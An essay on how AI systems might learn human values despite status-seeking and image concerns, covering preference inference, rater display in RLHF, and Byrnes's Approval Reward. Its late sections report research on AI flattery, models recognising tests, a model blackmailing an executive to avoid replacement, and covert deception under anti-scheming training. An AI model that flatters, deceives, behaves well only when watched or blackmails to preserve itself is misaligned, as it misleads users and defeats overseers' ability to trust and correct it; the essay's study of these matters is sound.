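In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Wei Dai doubted plans to rely on reflection because they assume that people suspect their moral views are mistaken and would like to correct them. He thought this was true of moral philosophers and some others, but that most people's morality comes from competing for status within a group, and that reflection would not lead them to stop competing.

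Suppose a man has risen in a strict sect by denouncing heretics. If he knew more scripture and thought faster, he might find more heretics, or he might lose his faith. The outcome depends on who he talks to while he reflects and what they admire. The AI system's designers would have to choose those conditions for him. If they let him reflect alone or among strangers, they would remove the sect's influence, but they would be acting on their own view that this influence is a distortion.

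Wei Dai concluded that even solving some versions of the alignment problem might not prevent enormous suffering or waste. Part of him was more afraid of many futures in which people had solved the problem than of one in which a badly designed AI wiped out life.

One reply was that nearly everyone's morality depends on something like status, including that of moral philosophers, whose group awards it for different things, so people can't be divided into those who reason and those who compete for status. If this is right, there is no disinterested group whose reflection we could safely use instead of everyone else's. But there is also some reason for hope, because a philosopher who gains status by finding errors in her own argument has a selfish reason to find them. A group that admires the right things can therefore make competition useful, though it would still have to work out what those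 things are.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

An AI system might learn which aims actually motivate people by watching them for long enough. In one form of this, called inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and infers a reward function, a rule that scores actions by how well they serve the person's aims. The inference would be easy if people always chose the action that scores best, but they make mistakes, so the system must also learn how they get from aims to actions.

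Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't reveal both. They write *R* for the reward function and *π* for the person's policy, which says what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner, *p*, turns rewards into policies and contains all of the person's skill, bias and stupidity. An explanation fits the person if

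*p*(*R*) = *π*.

For any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*.

For example, suppose a woman gives to sick children at a charity dinner, when an anonymous gift of the same size would have helped ten times as many children.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
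|---|---|---|
| To help sick children | Gives to whatever cause someone puts in front of her | Gives at the dinner |
| Status | Chooses whatever brings the most of it | Gives at the dinner |
| To avoid status | Always chooses what she wants least | Gives at the dinner |

In the first row she cares and is biased, and in the second she seeks status and is rational. The third row is absurd, but it fits equally well.

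Offering her a chance to give in private would not fully separate the first two. If she refuses, she was probably after status, but she may instead care about the children and forget them when nobody mentions them. We can describe such a bias to fit any new observation, and even a complete record of what she would do in every situation would not rule it out. The experiments on audiences, escape and anonymity avoid this problem only because researchers assume that people pursue their aims fairly sensibly, which is reasonable, but we can't infer it from the behaviour itself.

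#### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some useless explanations are among the simplest. One is that the woman wants nothing and just follows her policy. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly. Once a program describes what she does, it needs only a few more lines to produce either explanation.

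A sensible explanation must also state how strong each of her biases is and when each applies. The researchers argue that this takes a lot of extra information, though they present that claim as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. We can't even use simplicity to determine whether she likes or hates what she gets, because reversing both her aims and her way of choosing, as in the third row, hardly lengthens the program.

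A system can't rule out a large loss by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, as long as every reward function remains possible, any course of action could fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. If the worst mistake would lose 100 points, no course of action guarantees a loss below 50.

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a likely aim and as roughly rational behaviour. The two researchers hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer what a person wants.

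This again raises the choice between Wei Dai's options. If a system assumed that people are good at getting what they want, it would explain the gift at the dinner as a rational bid for status. If it assumed that what people would endorse after reflection is a good guide to their aims, it would explain the same gift as a mistake. The system can't determine which assumption to make by observing the woman further.

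Brain evidence might help, since the theorem concerns only behaviour. Two people could do the same thing in every situation for different internal reasons, as one reader of Wei Dai's post suspected. If a brain signal for expected praise predicted her gifts, the status explanation would be more plausible. We would still not know whether the system should serve that signal or help her resist it.

### When an AI system hears about the origin of our values

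An AI system that learned what we value might also learn why we value it. It would then encounter the argument that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, so we should trust them less. Dale and Saad show that this argument matters even if it is unsound, because an AI system might accept it anyway.

An AI system that serves a person's idealised preferences, meaning those the person would have if fully informed, must still deal with evolutionary explanations of human values. A fully informed person would know how evolution shaped those values, and might want to take that into account or to follow experts who do, in which case the system would have to do the same. The person would consider, for example, the theory that people admire altruists because altruists make good partners, and we can't say in advance what the person would do about it. Evolutionary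 explanations could also affect whose preferences to include. If someone's views came largely from evolved hostility to outsiders, a procedure for combining everyone's preferences might give those views less weight or none.

The technical difficulties are just as serious. A system that first met such arguments after its release might change its values when nobody was ready for it. Keeping the arguments out of its training data would probably fail, because their premises are scattered through biology and philosophy. If the system noticed the gap, it might infer that its makers had hidden the arguments because they were sound. A system that accepted every such argument could look for arguments against whichever of its values it wanted to lose.

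Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems that people can correct and that err on the side of changing their values too little. A safe system could become dangerous by responding badly to these arguments, though responding well would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. Dale and Saad compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes as long as none is fatal.

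They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if a large majority or all of them agreed. For example, they imagine three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict duties, and one from common-sense morality. Testers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing.

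This would be a useful restraint where doing nothing is safe, but as they note, doing nothing isn't safe in a car on a motorway. It also doesn't settle which of a person's motives to serve. All three members of this parliament would reason from moral views that people are happy to profess, so none would argue for status. Leaving status out may be right, but whoever chose the members would have made that decision before the first vote.

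### Reading values from evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to avoid moral philosophy altogether by defining human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include a liking for flowers, honesty and warm weather, what each person wants for themselves and their relatives (such as all the money in every bank in town), and the compromises that let people live together (such as the rule that the money isn't theirs). According to the post, evolutionary psychology can't yet describe these adaptations accurately, but it does give AI systems a clear subject to study.

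The definition covers both parts of Wei Dai's agent, since a craving for status and a concern for children are both adaptations and so count as human values. But the definition doesn't rank them. The post accepts that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which leaves many pairs unranked. Killing everyone is clearly at the bottom, but there may be no answer to whether a hospital wing is better than an anonymous gift.

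Readers objected that human values conflict, and that evolution is more likely to have produced loyalty to one's own tribe than concern for everyone. The post's author answered that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, people should treat the whole species as their tribe. That is good advice, but it comes from thinking about consequences our ancestors never faced, not from the motives that evolution produced.

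The sharpest exchange was about whether the post recommends something while claiming only to describe. The post argues that giving moral weight to constructed AI systems is a "maladaptive category error" that could lead to human extinction, and insists that this is practical advice, not a moral judgement. One reader called it a moral judgement in disguise and told the author to "just own it". The author replied that he had only said what would happen *if* people did this, and had left the judgement that extinction is bad to readers.

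The reply works for that one sentence, because a doctor can likewise say what sugar does to the body without saying that anyone ought to stay healthy. But it doesn't work for the whole proposal. Someone still has to decide that an AI system should serve our evolved preferences rather than, for example, our considered judgements or the number of our descendants, and that everyone's preferences count equally. The post bases equal weight on our evolved sense of fairness, but the wish for all the money in the bank is just as much a product of evolution. Biology can't supply these decisions, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

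The post returns to reflection when discussing evolved desires that now do harm, such as the love of sugar. People who enjoy sugar may still want help avoiding diabetes, and the author proposes that AI systems discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. The philanthropist could treat his love of status the same way. He might ask the system to stop him from sponsoring the opera, or he might decide that a little vanity is harmless as long as the hospital gets built.

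## How image concerns distort the evidence about human values

An AI system has to learn about people's motives from what they say, choose and rate, whichever of those motives it should serve. People may do all three to look good to others or to themselves. If this always exaggerated their moral concern by the same amount, designers could subtract the excess, but the amount depends on how designers ask.

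### The price of a life in Bonn

In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) offered 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. They calculated that €350 would pay to treat five patients, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die.

Some participants made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others filled in a price list, choosing between the donation and each of 21 amounts from €0 to €200, and the computer then picked one of these choices at random. The list shows how much money a person would turn down, not just whether they would turn down €100.

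The researchers also varied the audience. In the private condition, a randomly chosen participant handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. In the public condition, participants knew in advance that they would have to read their choices aloud to a committee of three, which would rate how prosocial they were. These are the percentages who preferred the donation to €100.

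| | Single choice | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 59 | 48 |
| In front of a committee | 63 | 72 |

The committee raised measured generosity by 24 percentage points when people filled in a list, but by only 4 when they made a single choice, which could have been chance. In private the list made people look less generous than the single choice did, and in public it made them look more generous. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, but the committee's effect was clearly larger with the list. Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. When they offered 366 other people a university shop voucher instead of a donation, the two methods gave similar results, as we would expect if the difference depends on having something to show off.

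They had predicted the reversal. On a list, the people who care most can stand out by turning down large sums, so anyone who wants to pass for one of them has to turn down large sums too. People who care only slightly about their image don't find this worthwhile, but people who badly want to look good do, because a list makes it cheap. Someone who turns down every amount up to €200 gives up only €100 on average, because the computer is as likely to pick a small amount as a large one. Someone who turns down everything up to €100 has only about an even chance of having to donate at all.

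In private, 26% of those who filled in a list turned down even €200, compared with 44% in front of the committee. A system that learned only from the public answers might infer that nearly half of people would not trade a human life for any sum. Bénabou and colleagues treat even the 26% as an upper limit on the share of people with such an absolute principle, since some who refused €200 might have accepted €1,000.

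### When a good intention is unlikely to cost anything

A choice that probably won't take effect is a cheap way to look good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a moral act costs a woman 10, she values the good it does at 4, and looking good is worth 1 to her. If her choice is sure to take effect, agreeing is worth 4 − 10 + 1 = −5, so she declines. If it takes effect one time in ten, agreeing is worth

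0.1 × (4 − 10) + 1 = +0.4,

so she accepts. She cares no more about the good than before, but she gets all the credit for saying yes and only a tenth of the expected loss. She will agree whenever the probability that her choice takes effect is below one in six.

The example assumes that people give her as much credit for a promise she probably won't have to keep. If they realise how little she is risking, both they and she should be less impressed by the promise.

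The Bonn experiment also had this feature. The researchers carried out the choices of only one pair in each session of about 19 people, so each participant's choice had roughly a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. This applied to both methods, but it may have raised all four percentages.

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more generous when their choice is less likely to count. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012), in which people were willing to pay more to protect endangered animals when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real. There was no significant difference for a restaurant voucher, which has no bearing on moral image. Grossman, however, found no clear increase in generosity when a choice was less likely to count.

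### Ratings and written principles

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly.

Suppose a well-paid user asks how to spend a bonus, and a rater must choose between a reply that suggests a holiday and one that suggests famine relief. The rater can prefer famine relief without giving up a holiday, and her judgement is one of many thousands, so even a faint wish to see herself as generous could decide her answer. The same wish could decide the answer of someone helping to write a principle that an AI system should give everyone's interests equal weight. If many people answer this way, a system could learn that people want far more sacrifice than they would accept in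 their own lives.

This is an inference from the theory, since the participants in Bonn were not rating a chatbot. Raters usually work alone, so social image may matter less to them than it did to people facing a committee. But they may still think about how their employer will see their answers. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI chose raters for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76%. A rater who wants to keep the job has some reason to give the answer she thinks other raters will give, which may be the more respectable one.

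The closest experiments come from Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university news article, reports stakes of $1 to $6 and roughly 200 to 300 participants in each of the five experiments. Participants who knew their responses would train an AI changed them to teach it to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training. They continued to respond this way in a later session, after learning that their responses would no longer train anything.

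This shows that people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them, but they may have wanted the AI to be fair. Rejecting an offer also costs money, which makes it better evidence of concern than a rating. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which participants rejected unfair offers when accepting them would have earned more. The researchers conclude that participants relied on intuition rather than calculating their gains. The intuition could be a love of fairness or, as Jordan and Rand would suggest, a habit of protecting one's reputation.

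#### Consistent answers can still be display

Some ratings may not express any value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. They looked for people whose answers were inconsistent in two sets of ratings. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

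Removing inconsistent raters would not remove display, however, because a rater who always picks the noblest answer will be highly consistent and may look like the most reliable person in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect genuine preferences to predict what people do. That is a much better test for display, but it requires information about raters' lives that a company would not normally have.

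### What language models say and what they choose

If the people who supply the data exaggerate their virtues, models trained on it might exaggerate theirs too. Researchers have looked for this by comparing the values a model endorses with the choices it makes. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use two terms from economics for this comparison in *Alignment Revisited*. Stated preferences are what someone claims to prefer, and often reflect ideals or socially desirable answers, whereas revealed preferences are what their choices show.

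Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. They asked two AI models directly which of two values mattered more, and then had them choose between actions in detailed moral dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' choices were also more consistent than their direct answers. Newer models have since replaced both.

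Part of this gap between stated values and choices may come from how the questions are asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering that two values were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers to direct questions were then neutral. When the researchers ranked values using only the remaining answers, the rankings matched the models' choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices were left to compare. Including a model's own ranking of values in its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking better, and often made the match worse.

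People's choices are usually better evidence of their values than their statements, because choosing involves giving something up. The dilemmas didn't require the models to give up anything, so both rankings came from answers to hypothetical questions. The main difference between the rankings is how detailed the questions were.

Questionnaires give clearer evidence of socially desirable answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models taking personality tests skew towards attractive traits, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. It also describes a study in which models avoided claiming to value pleasure when asked directly, but showed that value when asked indirectly.

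Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer personality questionnaires in the role of invented people. Because the researchers knew each person's intended personality, they could measure how far the answers strayed from it in a flattering direction. The bias was consistently large when the questions asked how much one agrees with a statement, as ordinary questionnaires do. It was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements, and the answers still largely matched the intended personalities.

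None of these four studies of models' answers shows that the gap or the flattery came from human data, because they tested only finished models. The models may have learned flattering answers from human writing or from raters, but their developers also deliberately train them to endorse certain values. Chiu and colleagues took their 16 values from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models. To test whether raters are responsible, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings given in public and one on ratings given in private, and see whether the first gave more flattering answers.

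### Ways of asking

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people give flattering answers to surveys: fear of practical consequences such as a fine, concern about what others will think, and the wish to protect their self-image. The remedy that works depends on the reason. The resulting errors can be very large. In one study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it.

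#### Anonymity

Anonymity can protect people from fines and gossip, but not from their own judgment of their answers. It also works only if people believe they are anonymous. Researchers showed in 2013 that the supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, could reveal who the workers were. Full anonymity is also difficult for companies that employ raters, because they need to compare each rater's answers over time to find those who are careless or have no opinion.

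Researchers can estimate the average answer to a sensitive question without learning what any individual would say. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. Half the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people it applies to. But Bursztyn and colleagues warn that such methods sometimes fail to improve accuracy, because they confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

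#### Real stakes

Making people pay for their answers also addresses self-image. In the invented example, the woman stops exaggerating once her choice has more than a one-in-six chance of taking effect. The Bonn results show that stakes don't remove the effect of an audience, and that researchers still have to choose between a list and a single question. Stakes are also expensive, and for many of the questions AI developers care about, such as whether a chatbot should tell a dying man the truth, raters have nothing suitable to stake.

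#### Indirect questions

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that asking what other people think, or wording a question so that an unflattering answer seems forgivable, may reduce the distortion caused by self-image concerns. But a cynic asked about others may give a low estimate of his neighbours' generosity and still be generous himself.

Researchers could adapt Okada and colleagues' method for human raters. Choosing between an honest answer and a kind one gives raters little chance to show off, since both are admirable. But the method works only if it leaves out disreputable options, so it could show how a donor weighs helping sick children against cleaning up rivers, but not how she weighs either against seeing her name on a hospital wing. A system managing her money would need that information.

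#### Deliberation

Group discussion can correct mistakes that none of these methods would catch, because people hear objections and learn facts they had overlooked. It also puts them in front of an audience, like the committee in Bonn, and may tempt them to outdo each other, like the parents who criticised the coach. Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the group has learned anything. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Oprea and Yuksel (2022) in which pairs of people with similar test results could see each other's estimates of their own performance. The more pessimistic partner moved towards the more optimistic one.

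One precaution would be to hold a secret ballot before and after the discussion. If people praise a principle in the meeting and then vote against it in secret, much of the praise was probably display. If their votes change between the two ballots, the arguments may have persuaded them, though persuasion doesn't always improve people's views, as with the debaters who came to believe the side they were assigned.

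### Whether private choices are truer

These remedies mostly assume that people reveal their values when nobody is looking. Bénabou and colleagues say that preferences that include the value of a good image are the right ones for predicting behaviour, but they treat intrinsic preferences as the relevant ones for moral judgements. One reason is that, in their model, one person's gain in reputation is another's loss. A government that added up what everybody said they would pay for clean rivers would count prestige as if it were a benefit to society.

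The objection is that a private choice can also misrepresent a person. A man who drinks too much tells his friends at dinner that he is quitting, then pours himself a whisky alone at midnight. He may have told them because he knew he would otherwise drink and hoped the thought of their disappointment would stop him. An AI system that took the whisky as his real preference and ordered another bottle would be acting on the impulse he was trying to control.

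People can also become more like the flattering picture they have of themselves, as utility customers who came to see themselves as responsible seem to have done. In one experiment that Bénabou and Henkel review, overconfident people worked harder at a later task, and their effort fell when they received accurate feedback. A woman who says in public that strangers matter as much as neighbours may be describing the person she is trying to become, and an AI system that looked only at her past donations would miss this.

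But someone with no intention of changing can say the same words. The system could privately offer her a standing order that starts in a year, the same test that the solicitor's friend could use. If she accepts, the system has good reason to count equal concern among her aims, even though she gives little now. A refusal would be weaker evidence that she lacks this aim, because she may be unsure what she will earn next year.

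## Whether AI systems could be moved by approval as people are

People's wish to look good makes it harder to learn what they value, but it also keeps many of them honest. If caring about approval makes people decent, designers might be able to make AI systems decent by giving them a similar concern.

### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed a version of this idea based on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Byrnes thinks the human brain also learns this way, from rewards built in by evolution, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that one of these built-in rewards is "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when someone we like or admire feels good about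 us, and bad when they feel bad about us.

Suppose a young cook who admires her head chef is alone in the kitchen and drops a chicken breast on the floor. She is about to put it back on the tray, but she pictures the chef's face, feels ashamed and throws it away. On Byrnes's account, her shame is a real punishment signal in the brain, even though the chef is absent, and the pride she feels afterwards is a real reward. He thinks most people get such signals thousands of times a day, and that the signals explain why people seek credit and status, follow social norms in private and punish those who break them.

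In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain how a thought alone can be rewarding or punishing. Genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but they can't build a detector for a spider somewhere out of view. If the sight alone were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes, so the reward system must also respond to thoughts that resemble the sight. Likewise, imagining the chef's disgust hurts because it resembles seeing it.

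This could explain how the habits Jordan and Rand describe persist in private, and why people act as their own audience. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues, who published a study of pride in 2018, also describe it as an internal reward for acts that others would value. One of them, Leda Cosmides, points out in a university news article by Andrea Estrada that people can't wait until after they act to find out what brings approval.

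The theory is still speculative. The groups of brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce Approval Reward are hypothetical, and he says he hasn't worked out all the details. One reader objected that a desire for approval can explain why people keep punishing dishonesty once others admire them for it, but not why anyone started. Byrnes answered that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and that onlookers learn from this anger what a person cares about.

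Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward largely determines which of their desires people endorse. On his account, someone who wants sweets but wishes they didn't is responding to what their friends and idols would think if they knew about the desire. Even saving up for a car feels good straight away, because the saver is proud of the plan. He argues that people have come to expect an immediate reward like this, so they are suspicious of a plan that seems to lack one. If a man says he took a well-paid job to give the money away, many people assume he really wanted the money.

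### Why rewarding good behaviour may not be enough

If a designer tried to give a robot the cook's conscience by secretly pressing a reward button whenever it followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would instead come to want people to notice it following them. His reason is that the reward is "behaviorist", which he explains in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* as depending only on visible actions or the state of the world. A robot that breaks a rule unseen therefore loses nothing. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says that such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

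*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes how people can avoid this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, but he wouldn't want to trick Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please Hugh if it worked, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning it is appalled.

| Alex's plan | Hugh's approval if the plan works | Imagined Hugh's approval of the plan now |
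|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 2 | 6 |
| Hide the mistake | 8 | −10 |

A system that maximises Hugh's later approval will hide the mistake. Alex will admit it if he cares enough about what he imagines Hugh would think, though Byrnes allows that other motives could outweigh that concern.

Some researchers are trying to get a similar effect by training AI systems differently. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a method called MONA. It trains a system to choose each action according to whether a human thinks the action is generally good, without rewarding the system for what the action leads to later. This is meant to prevent the system from earning a high score through a series of steps its designers didn't want. If a system took a first step towards hiding a mistake, for example, it would get no credit when the deception later succeeded. But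 the system could still learn to choose actions that only look good to the human judging them.

Byrnes expects that powerful AI systems built mainly by reinforcement learning will be ruthless unless their designers add something like Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. He estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce social norms for their own sake, and he expects 0% of these AI systems to. The difference matters because institutions depend on such people. A police force can root out a few corrupt officers only if most officers are honest.

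Byrnes thinks today's language models are different because they learn mostly by imitating human writing, and most humans aren't ruthless. He doesn't take a side on whether this decency will last as the models improve, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with fully general abilities. One reader objected that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to train language models, and that models that start by imitating people may keep human-like goals as they become more capable. Byrnes's 99% figure is a rough guess about people, while the 0% is his prediction about systems that don't yet exist.

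### Evolution and social status

Evolution offers another reason for hope. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution succeeded in making people pursue status. People recognise and seek it whether their culture awards it for wealth, technical skill or victory in war, and some spend decades on careers that would have made no sense to their distant ancestors. The post argues that this success is missing when people cite evolution as a failed attempt at alignment, as they often do because natural selection favoured genes that spread yet produced people who use condoms.

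People also still pursue status even though it has lost some of its original benefits. Lecture slides from the University of Utah (2020) describe a study by von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in which status raised men's reproductive success by about the same amount whether it came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. According to the slides, high-status people in modern industrial societies probably don't have more children.

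The post's author later narrowed the argument. Evolution did not align people with its own "goal", but it did lead them to make long-term plans around an abstract idea, not just around sights and tastes. If evolution could do this without foresight, AI developers might manage it too.

Many readers were unconvinced, and the most damaging objection was that status was never a goal of evolution. If a developer trains an AI system to be helpful and it ends up pursuing paperclips instead, the training hasn't succeeded, however steadily the system pursues them. Developers need to choose the goal in advance, not just find a pattern in whatever goals emerge.

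Status would also be a dangerous goal to give an AI system. One reader pointed out that status is a form of power, and people don't want AI systems to maximise their own power. The drive for status can lead people to donate generously or to denounce heretics to rise in a sect, depending on what others admire.

Culture may also explain some of the apparent success. Schools, armies and companies use ranks, ceremonies and titles to motivate people through their desire for status. Culture changes faster than genes, so people may have built these institutions to suit that desire. An AI system's desire for approval might not suit them.

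It is also unclear whether people have a single drive for status. A boy may want to sit at the popular table at lunch and also dream of being a film star, without having any idea that connects the two. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes instead proposes one drive to feel liked or admired and a separate one to feel feared. Another theory is that people want status because it gives them influence over the future, which is useful for almost any goal. In that case, people could seek status without having evolved a specific drive for it.

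### Building the drive into a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving AI systems Approval Reward and "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's pleasure rewarding. He fears that a powerful system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss. Approval Reward might prevent this by making the system take pride in respecting what people want. He would leave out the human drives that make us enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

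One danger is that the system might learn to seem good without being good. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because people react to how honest someone seems, so he doesn't want a system to get its standards mainly by seeking the approval of someone it admires. In his example, a man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine first and then comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm. Byrnes hopes that a dislike of being confused could grow, in the second way, into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He admits that this would be a convoluted way to make a machine honest.

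When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. In people, this may work only because there is some chance of being caught, however small. A very powerful AI system that was certain it could get away with a lie might feel no such pressure. Byrnes tentatively answers that pride in being honest can survive even a huge difference in power, but that this won't happen automatically. A system with a simple craving for admiration would be worse, because it might brainwash people into adoring it.

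Even an imagined judge may not be reliable. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post reported that he replaced the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he had chosen, and then felt proud of selfish acts. Another reader asked what would correct an imagined judge who approved of the wrong things. An AI system must also care about human approval in particular, just as people want to impress other people but don't care about impressing birds.

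### Flattery and the effects of suspecting a test

Developers already train chatbots on human approval by rewarding answers people like, though they don't give the chatbot anything like an imagined judge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

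Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, yet participants rated these answers as better. Training a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward it for giving bad advice.

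Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one random test and one random real case, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

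*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs might explain some of the gap.

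*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) provides better evidence that suspecting a test changes what models do. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to think about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when the researchers varied how much the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, more awareness of a test led to fewer covert actions, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the best current systems.

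### How far the likeness to people goes

The behaviour resembles the effect of an audience on people in that cues that someone may be judging can improve conduct even though the act itself is the same. Concern for the victim can't easily explain why a model would behave better in a test. A fictional executive can't be hurt, so a system that cared only about victims would have less reason to hold back from blackmail in a test than in real life.

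The size of the effect is harder to compare. Being watched typically makes people only moderately more generous, while the gap in the blackmail experiment was very large. But that scenario was designed to provoke bad behaviour, unlike most experiments on human generosity. Suspecting a test also differs from being watched, because a test may involve no real harm, whereas a driver who scrapes a car in front of a witness knows that the damage is real.

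Saying that a flattering chatbot "wants to be liked" may be only a figure of speech. A person who flatters the boss may get a promotion, and will be disappointed if the flattery fails. A chatbot usually gains nothing from a particular user's good opinion, unless its developers later use that conversation for training. It may flatter people because flattery won approval during training, even if it does not seek approval now. It may also have picked up flattery from human writing.

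A model that behaves well in tests may be trying to satisfy its evaluators, or it may have learned to be careful with the kind of text that tests contain. The second possibility is like the habits Jordan and Rand attribute to people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for reward is a natural product of training because it is a simple goal, but that the same reasoning makes several related motives plausible. We can't tell from good training scores which of these motives a model has.

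### Telling a standard from a wish for approval

To apply Adam Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it, researchers need cases where the right answer would earn a worse rating. Suppose an AI system prepares a charity's accounts, and a second program checks only that the totals match. The system discovers that it counted one grant twice last year and the checker missed it. Reporting the error will lower its rating, so staying silent would suggest that it cares more about the rating than about accurate accounts.

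An AI system that reports an error may have an internal standard, but it may also suspect that someone planted the error to test its honesty. Researchers could run the same case with and without clues that it is a test, and check whether the system noticed the clues. A system with a firm standard should report the error either way. They could also give the system an answer key that contains a mistake, and see whether it gives the correct answer even though that answer will be marked wrong.

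These tests become less useful once developers train on them, because a system could learn to admit mistakes only in cases that look like tests of honesty. Researchers would have to keep some kinds of case out of training, including some where honesty disappoints everyone who might be watching. For example, the charity's director might say he would rather not hear about any errors before the annual meeting. A system that wants his approval then has a reason to keep quiet, but one that cares about accurate accounts still has a reason to tell him.
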